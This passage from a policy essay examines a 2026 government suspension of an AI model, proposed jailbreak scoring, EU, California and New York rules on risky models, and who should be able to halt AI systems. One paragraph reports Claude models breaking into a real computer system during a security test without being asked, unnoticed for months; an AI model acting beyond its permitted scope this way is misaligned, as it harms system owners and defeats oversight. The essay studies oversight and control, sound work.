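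Anthropic warned that no developer could release new models if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one, because it thinks no developer can prevent them all. It has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would add little to what attackers can do with existing tools, so it would score low on that measure. Such a scale might have helped both sides on 12 June, although the companies drafting it sell the models.

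The suspension also targeted the wrong problem. The government halted a model because people might misuse it, but in April, Claude models had broken into a real computer system during a security test without being asked to. Nobody had noticed by June, including the government and Anthropic, so the government could not have used its power to halt models in response.

### Legal duties when a developer finds a risk

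The government had to use export controls partly because US law has no ordinary procedure for withdrawing an AI model. In its statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in statute. The laws that came closest to this by late 2026 were in the European Union, California and New York.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to take appropriate measures, which may include restricting or withdrawing it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall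 a model.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law contains no general duty to stop a system that turns out to be dangerous.

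New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Laws like California's are only as strict as the frameworks that companies write. A company can break the law by carrying on after it has promised to pause. But if its framework says only that it "may consider" pausing, it has promised almost nothing, so the law could encourage companies to promise less. California requires a company to publish its reasons for any significant change to its framework, which stops it from significantly weakening the framework in secret.

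These laws are also aimed at much larger disasters than any that occurred in 2026. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that. A regulator could treat the breach as a sign that something worse might follow, but would then face the same uncertainty as the developer.

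### Who should be able to stop a system

Company staff see the most and can act fastest. An engineer at OpenAI can cut off a research job in under a minute, which no regulator could do. But their employer loses money when they halt something, and few companies have given anyone enough independence to resist that pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a dedicated risk executive, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. OpenAI has since promised to specify who can pause an activity and who can approve a restart.

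Outside evaluators lose less from a delay, but so far they have depended on companies for access and have had no power to stop anything. METR and Redwood Research reached OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach was over. Evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei proposed, could see a warning in time to act, but they might come to share their hosts' assumptions, as NASA's engineers and managers came to share one another's. A company that can end their access at will can probably also discourage them from using any power it gives them.

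Only governments can stop every company within their borders at once, which would answer the competition argument there. They can also act on evidence that companies don't have, such as intelligence about foreign hackers. But they often know less about the systems than the companies do, and they have their own interests. The order of 12 June came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the administration over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but outsiders can't easily check because the government never published its reasons for the order.

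The warning also came from an interested party, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models. These ties make malice less likely, but they show why a government shouldn't rely on one company's report about another company's product. Nolan quotes a policy researcher, Ben Murphy, who fears that the order will make AI companies less open with the government. If he is right, the government will have less information for its next decision. Companies may also comply. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, which shows that officials can influence a release without formal power to stop it.

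These strengths and weaknesses suggest that who controls a halt should depend on how long it lasts. Staff could stop any job immediately, without justifying it first. If the halt followed a serious warning, they would need an outside evaluator's agreement to restart, and the evaluator would have to answer within a few days so that doubtful cases didn't drag on. A government could order a company to withdraw a released model, but the order would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless officials showed their evidence to a court or an independent technical panel, in private if necessary. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its order against Fable 5 by 26 June, the day it began to relax the order.
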